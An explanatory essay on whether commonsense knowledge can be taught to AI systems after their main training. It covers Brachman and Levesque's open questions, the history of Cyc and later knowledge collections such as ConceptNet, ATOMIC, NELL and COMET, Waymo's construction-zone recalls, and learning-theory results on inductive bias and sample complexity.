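# Can common sense be taught after the fact? Learning general knowledge from experience and from instruction

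## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Common sense is the practical judgement that people expect of nearly every adult, such as knowing that a dropped cup falls and so not letting go of one over a tiled floor. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have wanted machines to have it since at least 1958, when John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, published "Programs with Common Sense". Common sense is the use of commonsense knowledge, the everyday facts and rules of thumb that nearly everyone knows and few people state. In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2022) define common sense as "the ability to make effective use of ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge" in reaching ordinary, practical goals.

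Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque are computer scientists who have worked together on how programs can represent knowledge. One of the open problems in their paper is whether common sense can be taught "after the fact", either to an adult or to an AI system whose main training is over. They remark that some self-help books seem to imply that it can, and ask what would follow for machines if so.

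### A traffic light stuck on red

Their book of the same year, *Machines like Us*, gives the example of a self-driving car on its way to collect a grocery order. In Penguin Random House's summary, the car meets a traffic light stuck on red and sits there indefinitely, because its skill at following lanes and calculating routes doesn't help. A human driver would soon work out what had happened and find a way round.

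Henry Kautz (2023), in a review of *Machines Like Us*, gives the example in more detail. After five minutes the light has still not changed. It may be broken, in which case the driver can make a U-turn, go down a block and cross at the next intersection. But if the driver hears a marching band and the date is 4 July, the best explanation is that the street is closed for a parade, and the next intersection may be no better. The driver then needs a route that does not cross the parade or, failing that, a different shop.

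Very little of this is knowledge about driving. The driver must know that red lights normally last a minute or two, that machines break, that waiting will not fix a broken light, that Americans hold parades on 4 July, and that one grocery shop is often as good as another. Using this knowledge is a separate task. Waiting at a red light is routine and nearly always right, so the driver has to notice that this wait is no longer normal, drop the routine, recall the few relevant facts out of the many thousands a person knows, settle on an explanation and change the plan.

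A driver could have learned all this from experience, which here means from observations or the results of their own actions, without anyone stating the rule. Someone who has waited at thousands of red lights has a feel for how long they last, though few drivers could say how many seconds. The driver could also have learned it by instruction, which means from a statement of the rule, fact or procedure, as when a parent in the passenger seat says that the light is obviously broken and there is no use waiting. Most people have had some of both, so it is hard to separate their effects afterwards.

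Instruction has a limit in cases like this one. In an interview for TechTarget's *The need for common sense in AI systems*, Levesque pointed out that nobody can foresee everything that will happen and write it all down in a manual. A driving handbook may well cover dead traffic signals, but it is unlikely to mention marching bands.

### The four questions

Under the heading of learning, Brachman and Levesque ask four things, which come to this in plain words:

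1. What would a machine look like that learned general knowledge of the kind found in Cyc, the long-running project to write such knowledge down by hand?
2. How would a machine learn to use the knowledge it has already learned?
3. Can a machine learn the architecture that common sense needs, or must that be innate?
4. Can anyone teach common sense after the fact?

The question about architecture concerns the machinery of control: what interrupts a routine, how attention moves to relevant background knowledge and away from unpromising knowledge, and when to switch from quick judgement to slow analysis. A machine could have every fact about traffic lights built in and still lack this machinery.

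The four questions rest on the claim that knowing even a vast number of commonsense facts is not the same as having common sense. People who tell a friend to use a little common sense want the friend to use background knowledge in deciding what to do next. Brachman and Levesque compare most earlier commonsense programs to calculators for facts. A researcher picks the relevant statements, presses a button, and reads off an inference that is of no use to the program itself. Their example is a demonstration in which Cyc drew complex conclusions about *Romeo and Juliet*. They grant that the system used commonsense knowledge, but the person who posed the question had already decided what mattered, and in the traffic example nobody does this.

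Kautz accepts most of this but objects to how the book's imagined machine chooses among explanations. The book relies on default rules, which state what is typically true. Any observation has an unlimited number of possible explanations, and a system that works only with defaults needs an explicit rule to break the tie between each pair of competing explanations under every possible combination of conditions. Ten explanations make 45 pairs, and twenty yes-or-no conditions (is it a holiday, is there music, are the street lamps out) make about a million combinations, so the system could need about 47 million tie-breaking rules for one red light.

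Kautz would have the machine reason with probabilities instead. Bayes' rule, in the form that compares two explanations, is

P(parade | band) / P(broken | band) = [P(parade) / P(broken)] × [P(band | parade) / P(band | broken)]

Suppose that on an ordinary day a broken signal is 20 times as common a cause of a five-minute red light as a parade, and that a driver is 100 times as likely to hear a band when there is a parade as when there isn't. (The numbers are invented.) A driver who hears no band should guess that the signal is broken, but hearing one makes the odds 100 to 20, or five to one, in favor of a parade. On 4 July the starting odds are different but the same formula applies, so nobody has to write a new rule.

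The objection seems right as far as it goes, and it matters for the choice between experience and instruction. Using knowledge well takes some sense of how common things are, and people seldom state frequencies when they give advice. "Lights sometimes break" contains no number, but drivers pick up a rough one over the years without intending to. But Bayes' rule doesn't supply the candidate explanations or the probabilities, so a machine that used it would still need some way to get them.

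### How a neural network learns

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is, in effect, a very long formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights, of which a large system has billions or more. Training repeats one small step. A program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer and scores the error as a single number, the loss L. For every weight w it then works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

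w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the shift. No one writes a rule into the network at any point.

A language model learns this way from text, by predicting what comes next. Take the sentence "The light had been red for ten minutes, so it was probably broken." Given everything up to "probably", the network assigns a probability p to each word that might follow, and the loss is −ln p for the word that did. If the network gave "broken" a probability of 0.05, the loss is about 3.0; had it given 0.5, the loss would have been 0.7. (In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

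Developers first train a model on an enormous body of data, a stage called pretraining. In fine-tuning, they train the pretrained model further on a smaller, more selective set of data, such as model answers to questions, or they reward its successful attempts at a task. Both kinds of fine-tuning change the model's weights. In-context instruction leaves the weights unchanged. A person or another program gives the model some text along with the task, and the text affects the model only while it is in the input. For an AI system, then, teaching after the fact can mean fine-tuning it on accounts of broken signals, or adding a line to its instructions saying that a light that stays red for several minutes is probably broken.

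Reading does not fit neatly under either experience or instruction. The text that a language model trains on is full of rules, warnings and advice, so in one sense people have told the model a great deal. But the model learns by adjusting its weights to make the next word less surprising, not by accepting statements as beliefs or rules. This is a way of learning from observations that happen to be sentences. A rule that a child might accept after one hearing may affect the model only slightly on one reading and a good deal after a thousand differently worded ones. Much of the text also records other people's experience, so the model can read about a stuck light without having waited five minutes at one. Brachman and Levesque ask how learning differs when the knowledge comes through language, and language models have made that a practical question.

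### What "innate" can mean

The third of the four questions depends on a word with at least three senses when people apply it to a machine.

It can refer to the architecture and the learning rule, which are how the parts of the network connect and how its weights change. A network that applies the same small detector at every position in an image will from the start treat a dog on the left much like a dog on the right, though it has no information about dogs.

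It can refer to a network's weights before training starts. Developers usually set them at random, but they can also copy them from a network that has already been trained.

It can also refer to specific content, such as the assumption that objects go on existing when nobody can see them. A programmer can write such content in by hand. Kautz notes that most research on knowledge representation has worked this way, which in humans would correspond to evolution wiring basic concepts into the brain. Those who favour a blank slate hold that people and machines learn all of it.

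These senses overlap, because starting weights can carry content that nobody wrote down, and arguments about innateness often go wrong by switching between them. Evidence that a learner needs a suitable architecture does not show that it needs built-in facts. The core knowledge hypothesis, that infants start with a few specialised systems for objects, agents, places and number, is a claim about content. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, whom Brachman and Levesque quote, thinks that people begin with "more content than we thought" and with more learning mechanisms too, which is a claim about both content and architecture.

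The starting point also matters. For someone fine-tuning a model, it is the pretrained weights, which already reflect everything the model learned from its pretraining text. Whether to call that knowledge innate is partly a matter of taste, but a model at this stage is more like an adult picking up a self-help book than a newborn.

### Possession, unprompted use and transfer

A claim to have taught common sense to a person or a machine needs three kinds of support, and having one does not guarantee having another.

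The easiest to check is possession, meaning whether the learner has the knowledge at all. A tester can ask what it means when a traffic light stays red for ten minutes and see whether the answer is sensible. Exams and most question-and-answer benchmarks measure this.

A test of unprompted use puts the learner in a situation where the knowledge matters, without mentioning that knowledge. For example, the driver is on the way to the shop and the light is red, but nobody has asked about faulty signals. Levesque made the same distinction in the TechTarget interview, saying that a system's principles have to guide what it does, and that reciting them when asked is not enough. Unprompted use is hard to test fairly because almost any experiment gives the learner a hint that something is unusual.

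Transfer means applying a lesson to situations unlike those in which it was learned. A driver who has learned only to make a U-turn at broken lights can pass a test of unprompted use at every broken light in town. A test of transfer would use a different problem, such as a car-park barrier that will not rise or a lift whose doors stay open. Testing teaching after the fact also requires comparing the learner's performance with their own before the lesson, or with that of a similar learner who never had it. Otherwise a good result may reflect what the learner could do already.

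Waymo's driverless taxis show that a capable system can fail to use its knowledge unprompted, and that this failure can be hard to tell from a lack of knowledge. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, lists six occasions in April when its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributed the May incidents to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

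That "and/or" leaves the cause open. A car that did not register the closure either failed to perceive it or lacked the knowledge to recognize it. A car that registered the closure but ranked another hazard higher failed to act on information it had, which is the failure Brachman and Levesque have in mind. Waymo addressed both possibilities by improving recognition of construction zones, giving them higher priority, and making the cars slow down whenever they detect that they may be in one. The change in priorities suggests, but does not prove, that recognition was not the only problem.

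By 29 June every affected car had the new software. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that on 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Six days later California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the new recall notice as describing "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, so this notice also combines the recognition fault with the avoidance fault.

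By the usual measures these cars drive well. Waymo told Sataua that the November incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and it counts 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over more than 270 million miles. Good driving combined with failures like those in November is the pattern Brachman and Levesque call brittleness, in which skill fails just outside what the system has prepared for. In a case similar to the stuck light, Waymo had to take its cars off the road during a San Francisco blackout because they could not cope without working traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*.

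Waymo's June update was a form of teaching after the fact, and the November closures tested whether it transferred. On the evidence so far, it transferred incompletely at best. However, the later recall also covered a newer generation of the driving system, so some of the software that failed in the autumn was not the software Waymo had corrected in June.

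## Hand-built knowledge bases such as Cyc

Cyc is the longest-running attempt to give a machine common sense by telling it things. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, started it in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. For the next four decades he and his staff wrote down, one statement at a time, what they thought nearly everyone knows. This is close to pure learning by instruction, because Cyc has no senses or past experience to draw on, and its builders put each rule into a format that the program could apply immediately.

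The statements in Cyc are very different from those in an encyclopedia. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives as examples that you have to be awake to eat, that you cannot remember events that have not happened yet, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. Lenat observed that nobody prints such things, and that saying them to another adult would probably confuse or insult that person.

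### How Cyc stores a statement and uses it

Cyc's knowledge base consists of terms and assertions. A term names a thing, a kind of thing or a relation. An assertion combines terms into a statement in CycL, a language based on formal logic. The relation *isa* puts an individual into a category, and *genls* ("generalizes to") puts one category inside another.

Almost every commonsense statement has exceptions. You can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery, and in total darkness you can see neither. Cyc's builders handle this with contexts, also called microtheories. Each context has its own assumptions, such as that there is enough light and the people involved are awake and sighted, and each assertion belongs to one or more contexts. "You cannot see anything" can then belong to the context for total darkness without contradicting the assertion about noses.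 Within a context, an assertion holds by default unless something overrides it.

A check that runs when someone enters a new fact shows how the pieces work together. The example comes from Witbrock, Matuszek and colleagues, in *Knowledge Begets Knowledge*, a paper by Cyc's developers from 2005. Suppose a volunteer mistakenly enters (isa Witbrock LawnFurniture), which means that Michael Witbrock is a piece of lawn furniture. Leaving out some intermediate categories, the assertions that matter are these:

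1. (isa Witbrock Person): Witbrock is a person.
2. (genls Person Animal): every person is an animal.
3. (genls LawnFurniture ManufacturedProduct): all lawn furniture is manufactured.
4. (disjointWith Animal ManufacturedProduct): nothing is both an animal and a manufactured product.

By definition, *genls* is shorthand for a rule: if X is an A, and A generalizes to B, then X is a B. From the first two assertions it follows that Witbrock is an animal. From the volunteer's entry and the third it follows that Witbrock is a manufactured product. The fourth rules out being both, so Cyc rejects the entry. (A footnote concedes that the fourth assertion may not be true for ever.)

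Nobody had to foresee this mistake, and the same assertion would stop someone from entering a horse as a teapot. This modest kind of transfer happens only because a programmer set up the check to run.

A general inference engine could reach the same result by trying every rule on every assertion that fits it, but with millions of assertions most of those attempts would be useless. Cyc therefore has special modules for common kinds of reasoning. One of them can follow the *genls* links upwards from Person and from LawnFurniture and look for two categories that exclude each other. Witbrock and colleagues counted more than 700 such modules, and Cycorp, which develops Cyc, now counts over 1,100. Using these modules is more efficient, but it means Cyc may miss conclusions that follow from its assertions.

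When default assertions conflict, Cyc compares the arguments for and against a conclusion rather than computing a probability. Lenat's team at first gave each assertion a numerical certainty, but stopped because dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Instead, an entry can state that one assertion is less likely than another. This closely resembles the pairwise tie-breaking that Kautz objected to in Brachman and Levesque's design, but Lenat had a good reason for it. People can tell a machine that parades are rarer than broken traffic lights, but they have to guess how much rarer, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants to teach common sense by statement.

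### The critical-mass argument

Lenat saw hand entry as a way to get a machine started, after which it would learn for itself. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) first sets out the argument in full. It starts from the complaint that expert systems, programs that applied specialist rules to tasks such as medical diagnosis, failed on cases their builders had not foreseen and took too much work to extend.

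One example is a rule that if a doctor asks a patient "do you have X?" and the answer is yes, then the patient has X. The rule seems sensible only because the reader knows what doctors, patients and interviews are. An expert system lacks this knowledge, so the rule might as well read "if the result of F083(A, B, C) was D, then conclude F002(B, C)". When the rule produces a wrong diagnosis because a patient lied about using illegal drugs, someone has to add that exception by hand, and do the same for each exception found later.

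In Cyc, the person who enters the rule also has to state that asking in an interview is a kind of querying. Querying is a kind of communicating, and the entry for communicating already holds the conditions for success: the listener has to understand the message and the speaker has to want to convey it. Another entry requires memories to be accurate. Cyc collects these conditions and negates them, which yields six ways for the rule to fail:

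- the patient didn't understand the question
- the doctor didn't really want to ask it
- the doctor misunderstood the reply
- the patient didn't want to give the true answer
- the patient misremembered
- the doctor misremembered what the patient had said

Cyc also has an assertion that doctors provide patients with a service, so it can mark the second as unlikely. None of these conditions came from medicine. But the designers picked this example, and Cyc lists all the ways the interview can fail only when someone asks for them.

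Lenat also argued that people learn something new by finding something similar that they already know and noting the differences, which is why a child may ask whether a Volkswagen will grow up to be a big car. A learner that knows little has little to compare with, so it learns slowly whatever its learning method. Reading also requires prior knowledge. To tell which kind of pen is meant in "the box is in the pen" and "the pen is in the box", a program needs to know the usual sizes of boxes, writing pens and playpens. So a machine needs knowledge in order to read, but it would need to read to get that knowledge without much human labour. Lenat proposed that people enter enough knowledge by hand, about a million assertions, for the machine to take over by reading, asking questions and generalising.

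The team planned to encode about 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, chosen to be as different from one another as possible, along with everything a reader must already know to understand them. To understand the team's example "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened," a reader must realise that Wellington was still alive and heard the news, and know that news of famous people travels, especially to their old enemies. A staff of 10 to 50 would then add the other 30,000 or so articles by copying the most similar existing entry and editing it, for example by turning a copy of the pewter entry into one for Britannia metal. The team expected this stage to take about 150 person-years, at a paragraph per person per day, and the whole project to take about a decade.

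The critical-mass idea also implied that each new article would require fewer new commonsense entries as the knowledge base grew. In autumn 1985 each one required dozens. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would settle at about one new entry for every ten articles. They wrote that if the rate did not fall, that would itself be an interesting finding about common sense.

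### What came of the forecasts

For a while the project seemed to be on schedule. In their midterm report, *CYC*, Lenat and Guha (1990) argued that it might be finished within another five years. Lenat (1995) reported that the knowledge base held about a million assertions and 100,000 terms after a "person-century" of work, and that the system was approaching the point where reading and machine learning could begin to take over, which he had expected to happen in the mid-1990s.

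Lenat's estimate of the knowledge Cyc needed kept growing, however. In Wired's *CYC-O* (1994), an interviewer asked why it had gone from one million rules to two million and then four million. Lenat replied that his team had drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are, and that another 20 to 40 million items would have to be added over the next decade. Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut* reproduces a passage by the journalist David Auerbach that puts the figure at 100 million, at a time when Cyc had five million. Raw counts are a crude measure, as Lenat pointed out, since one assertion that most professions exclude one another can replace a million such as "surgeons are rarely masons". Still, the estimate rose a hundredfold, which one would not expect if new entries were becoming rare.

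Cyc also did not take over the work of building its own knowledge base. In 2005, when the base held 2.2 million assertions, Witbrock and colleagues wrote that comprehensive common sense would need substantially more, and they still listed automatically extracting facts from text as future work. In 2021, Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* still credited the knowledge base to a large team of people "painstakingly identifying and formally axiomatizing" its rules.

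The 2005 paper is nevertheless the best evidence on what hand-entered knowledge can do for further learning, because it reports how fast people added facts. Some tools worked well. With one, lightly trained people filled in blanks on a form and entered half a million assertions about terrorist attacks, at an average of 96 an hour. Another used Cyc's categories and vocabulary to pick plausible candidates from web pages, such as things that cafés might sell, for people to accept or reject. They reviewed 609 suggestions an hour and accepted 414 of them. Cyc's existing knowledge clearly made it easier to add facts of these kinds.

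Rules were much harder. Few untrained people could write them, even with tools designed to help, and many specialists struggled to distinguish a statement about cafés in general from a statement about one café. The team therefore ran a program that generalised from facts already in the base, and it proposed about 300 rules. Of these, 7.5% were correct as they stood and 35% needed minor editing. A reviewer could judge about 20 an hour, which yielded one and a half finished rules and seven that needed minor editing, compared with roughly three an hour for experts writing rules from scratch. The program helped if the editing was quick, but it was hardly learning by itself, since a person still had to judge every rule.

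Witbrock and colleagues blame a mismatch between what formal reasoning requires and how people think about their own reasoning. This seems to me the most useful result from Cyc on whether common sense can be taught by instruction, because a teacher has to be able to state a rule to teach it that way, and people often can't state rules they use every day.

Outsiders have had little chance to check how well Cyc reasons. The Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt questioned it in a short session in 1994 and told Stanford Magazine that both its knowledge and its reasoning fell short of what had been claimed. *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (MIT Technology Review, 2016), a story on Cyc's commercial launch, describes how the system flagged a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and people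 who sit next to each other usually know each other. This is some evidence that Cyc's commonsense knowledge is useful in practice, but it is one case, and it comes from the company selling the system.

Lenat died in August 2023, after 40 years on the project, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023). Cycorp still sells Cyc to businesses as "Machine Reasoning AI" and counts more than 25 million assertions and 1.5 million concepts. Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes an essay by Yuxi Liu, who estimated that 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years were spent on about 30 million assertions (nearly seven dollars each) and judged that the project had failed. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus acknowledges that many people write Cyc off, but credits Lenat as the first to try really hard to make this kind of AI work. Both views fit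 the facts, since Cyc is a working product and the takeover by machine learning that was meant to justify the cost never came.

### ConceptNet, ATOMIC and NELL

Other groups tried to collect general knowledge without paying logicians to write it. Three of their collections differ from Cyc in who supplies the entries and what the entries cover.

| Collection | Source of the entries | Typical entry | Size |
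|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Trained staff, some volunteers | Croissants contain flour | Over 25 million assertions |
| ConceptNet | Volunteers, dictionaries, other databases | cake AtLocation oven | About 21 million links (2017) |
| ATOMIC | Paid online workers | If X pays Y a compliment, Y feels flattered | About 877,000 entries (2019) |
| NELL | A program that reads the web, with some human correction | Louis Armstrong plays the trumpet | 120 million candidate beliefs (2018) |

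ConceptNet grew out of a website where members of the public typed in everyday facts. Each entry links two words or short phrases by one of a few dozen relations, such as UsedFor or AtLocation. Most of the 21 million links come from Wiktionary, an online dictionary, so volunteers contributed far fewer than 21 million. Their entries are decent. When Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus searched ConceptNet for things made of wood, nine of the top ten results were things like "table", "chair" and "pencil", and the tenth was "tree be plant and".

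The links leave out distinctions that matter for reasoning. *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, by Davis and Marcus, examines a fragment in which "cook" is a kind of person in one link and an activity in another, and both cooks and cakes are UsedFor satisfying hunger. Davis and Marcus imagine a well-meaning robot that fricassees the cook as a result. Some links always hold (eating involves swallowing) and others hold only occasionally (a person is in a restaurant), but nothing marks the difference. Cyc's contexts and more exact language are meant to prevent such confusion, but they also make Cyc so much work to write.

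ATOMIC, which Maarten Sap, Yejin Choi and colleagues released in 2019, covers social life. Online workers took about 24,000 short events, such as "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment", and filled in nine kinds of if-then statement about each, including why X did it, what X probably had to do first, how Y will feel and what Y may do next. These statements are looser than Cyc's assertions because they are free text, which an inference engine could not apply as rules. But they describe motives and reactions, which are a large part of what people mean by common sense.

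People write only a small part of the knowledge base for NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner. Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University gave it several hundred categories and relations, with 10 to 15 examples of each, and since January 2010 it has searched the web for more. Programs of this type use patterns of words. The phrase "pianists such as" followed by three names is evidence that all three are pianists, and if two of them appear in another list with a fourth name, the fourth may be a pianist too.

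By January 2015 NELL had 89 million candidate facts but high confidence in only about 2 million. Even these include oddities. It gave 90.3% confidence to the claim that "illustrations of swollen lymph nodes" is a lymph node, and it listed 9,047 amphibians and no poems. The more basic limitation is that most of its facts are the kind that people write down. Web pages may well mention that Louis Armstrong played the trumpet, but few have reason to mention that you must be awake to eat.

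### COMET: fine-tuning a language model on the entries

Antoine Bosselut, Choi and colleagues built COMET in 2019 by fine-tuning a language model on entries from ATOMIC or ConceptNet. They started from GPT, which OpenAI had pretrained on several thousand books. Each training example gave the model the first part of an entry and the relation, for instance the compliment and a marker for "how Y feels", and the model had to predict the ending. The loss was the one from the previous section, −ln p for each word of the correct ending. After training, the model could write endings for events that were in neither collection.

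This is a real case of teaching commonsense knowledge after the fact, and the results were good for the time. Human judges accepted up to 77.5% of the model's first-choice endings for ATOMIC and 91.7% for ConceptNet. It is less clear how much of this knowledge came from the entries. A network of the same design, trained on the same entries from random weights, did worse, and the pretrained model still wrote sensible new endings after training on only a tenth of ATOMIC. GPT probably had much of the knowledge already, and fine-tuning taught it to produce that knowledge in the required form. Later language models write such entries without any special training. The test also measured only whether the model had the knowledge. The judges checked whether endings were plausible, and the model never had to act on what it wrote.

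### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content and architecture

In 2008, before COMET, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, disagreed over whether machines mainly lack knowledge or the right design. Yudkowsky had praised EURISKO, a program that searched for new rules of thumb, as possibly the most sophisticated self-improving AI yet, and said Lenat built it "before he started wasting his life on Cyc".

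Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that Lenat himself had concluded from EURISKO that architecture is overrated and that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson found this reasonable. He granted that people could fault many of Cyc's choices, including its logic-like format, its secrecy and its focus on answering questions rather than acting, but he thought no other source came near it in size, scope and integration. He argued that if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat believed, serious AI projects would want to import Cyc's knowledge.

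Yudkowsky had answered Hanson's initial comment only with the titles of five of his own posts. Hanson took the main points to be that probabilistic methods work better than ad hoc logics, that being able to generate specific knowledge from general principles is better than being told a lot of it, and that words depend on hidden machinery in the mind, without which they are like levers detached from whatever they used to move. Hanson doubted that Lenat would disagree with any of this.

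I think the point about levers is a stronger objection than Hanson allowed, because Lenat had made nearly the same point against expert systems. Cyc's terms are better connected than F083 and F002, but if someone replaced every name in Cyc with a code, the lawn-furniture deduction would run exactly as before. The terms get their meaning within the system only from their links to other terms. The two sides disagree about whether enough links amount to understanding, and Lenat's side never produced the demonstration that would have settled it.

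Hanson thought AI systems would be able to use Cyc long before they could use ordinary human writing. But the language models that now lead the field learned mostly from ordinary writing, and Cyc played no noticeable part in their development. The probabilistic networks that Hanson thought Yudkowsky favoured have not led the field either. Lenat's view that a machine needs an enormous amount of knowledge has held up better than his view of how it would have to get that knowledge.

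### Why the collections fell short

Davis and Marcus (2015) list five obstacles to automating common sense, two of which apply to any attempt to teach it through explicit statements, whatever the format. The first is that many useful facts are individually rare. A robot waiter should not serve wine in a glass with a dead cockroach in it, but hardly anyone would think to write that down, and there are countless facts like it. The second is that more general rules could cover many such facts, but it is hard to know how general to make them. Sticking a pin in a carrot makes a hole in the carrot and not in the pin, and someone writing a rule for this must decide whether it also covers a spade in the ground, a finger through a knitted mitten, or a pin in water.

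The other three obstacles are that researchers barely understand many everyday domains, that simple-looking situations can be logically very complex, and that most everyday reasoning reaches only plausible conclusions, by methods that nobody knows how to combine. Their example of complexity is the scene in *The Godfather* in which a film producer finds a horse's head in his bed. Viewers understand the threat at once, but spelling it out means stating that the sender foresaw that the producer would realise what the sender could arrange. They also say progress is slow for a practical reason, because a little commonsense reasoning is of little use and the benefit comes only when most of the work is done.

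David Gunning, who was at DARPA, the US military's research agency, thought the main problem was the symbols themselves. In *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018), he wrote that Cyc's sharply defined concepts never quite match human ones, that questions in ordinary language never quite match Cyc's concepts, and that each application needs its own adjustments. NELL grows with less manual work, but its shallow entries support little beyond looking up answers. Gunning considered the lack of perceptual grounding the most serious gap. Someone who hears the word "door" can remember pushing one open, and can quickly simulate in their mind whether an elephant would fit through it. DARPA later funded systems that learn about objects from experience, as infants do.

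Each of these explanations is plausible, but the history of Cyc can't show which is right, because nobody tested the same assertions with a different way of reasoning or connected the same reasoning engine to a camera. Davis and Marcus noted that the goal of encoding 400 articles seems to have been quietly dropped early on. They also found no published systematic evaluation of Cyc, so the knowledge base may be much better or much worse than its reputation.

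Cyc's record is evidence against the strong form of Lenat's forecast, that about a million well-chosen statements would be enough for a machine to continue learning by itself. Cyc passed that number in the 1990s and now has at least 25 times as many, and people still do most of the teaching. The record is much weaker evidence against teaching common sense after the fact, because Cyc had no earlier experience for the statements to build on. A driver who hears that the light is obviously broken has spent years among machines, roads and other people, and that experience fills in what the sentence leaves out. Cyc's builders had to write that background knowledge down as further statements.

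## Theoretical arguments about what must be built in

Learning theory explains more exactly why a sentence can teach an experienced driver more than it could teach Cyc. Its basic result is that no learner can generalize from examples to new cases without some preference that the examples did not supply. Most people who argue about common sense accept this, but they disagree about whether a general preference for simple explanations is enough or whether a learner needs built-in ideas about objects, minds and causes.

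### Why examples alone are not enough

Suppose a machine has to learn when to turn round at a red light, and it registers four yes-or-no conditions: whether it has waited over five minutes, whether a band is playing, whether the street lamps are out, and whether it is a holiday. These combine into 16 situations. A rule assigns "wait" or "turn round" to each situation, so there are 2^16, or 65,536, possible rules. If the machine is given the right answers for ten situations, 64 rules fit them all. For each of the remaining six situations, 32 of those rules give "wait" and 32 give "turn round", so the ten examples don't help the machine choose.

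Tom Mitchell, who later led the NELL project, argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that a learner that treats all rules consistent with its examples equally can only memorise those examples. To generalise to new cases, it needs an inductive bias, which is anything other than the data that makes it prefer some conclusions to others. Examples include a preference for rules with few conditions and a built-in assumption that machines sometimes break.

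The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s generalise the point. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no problems, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). Any method that does better than chance on some problems must therefore do worse than chance on others. Researchers have often concluded that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner, which would support building in knowledge of objects or minds.

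That conclusion doesn't follow, because the average gives every possible problem equal weight and nearly all possible problems are noise. Goldblum and colleagues make this precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data. A long table of answers that follows a simple rule has a short program. A random table usually has no program much shorter than the table itself, since at most about two strings in a million can be compressed by 20 bits or more. Real data sets can be compressed a great deal. A learner with a general preference for simple patterns can therefore do well on many real problems and badly only on noise, where no learner is expected to succeed. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) makes a similar case for a bias towards structure that favours no particular domain.

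Goldblum and colleagues also tested how general the preference for simplicity is. They arranged tables of data about online clicks and airline delays as images, and trained networks designed for photographs on them. The tables have no spatial layout for these networks to use, but the networks still generalised and favoured the correct answers over random ones. Even untrained language models with random weights assigned higher probability to simple continuations of number sequences than to complicated ones.

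So the bias can be a broad preference for simplicity, but which hypothesis is simplest depends on the language in which the learner expresses it, as the textbook page *Limitations* (artint.info) points out. "The signal is broken" is a short rule for a learner that has the idea of a machine that can break, and a very long one for a learner that has to express it in terms of pixel brightness. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller example. Told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid, one learner might guess that "3,4 -> 5" is too, because it thinks about the number line, and another might guess "3,4 -> 3", because that shares more characters with the original. Each guess is reasonable given how that learner describes the string.

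The theorems therefore leave open whether the bias must be about objects, minds or causes. A more specific bias can make learning faster, and a standard result shows by how much.

### How many examples an instruction replaces

Imagine a learner that has a finite list H of candidate rules, one of which is right, and picks any rule that agrees with all m of its examples. Let ε be the error rate it can tolerate on new cases and δ the risk it will accept of ending up with a worse rule than that. In *COS 511*, lecture notes from Princeton, Schapire and Mittal (2013) prove that it has enough examples if

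m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The proof starts with a rule that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time. Such a rule has at most a 1 − ε chance of agreeing with one random example, so it has at most a (1 − ε)^m chance of agreeing with all m, which is never more than e^(−εm). The list has at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them agrees with all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the formula. The proof assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same source as the cases the learner will meet later.

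A learner choosing among 2^20 rules, about a million, with ε and δ both set to 0.05, needs (ln 2^20 + ln 20) / 0.05 = (13.86 + 3.00) / 0.05, or about 338 examples. If a teacher's hint, such as "it has something to do with whether the signal is working", leaves only 2^8 rules, the first logarithm falls to 5.55 and the learner needs about 171 examples. The hint carries 12 bits, equivalent to the answers to 12 yes-or-no questions, and replaces 167 examples, or about 14 per bit. If the learner could tolerate only 1% error, each bit would replace about 69.

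An instruction that names the rule needs only 20 bits, less than three typed characters. A learner that trusts the teacher then needs no examples. A learner that checks the rule first needs about 60, because the formula still gives ln(1/δ)/ε when the list contains only one rule.

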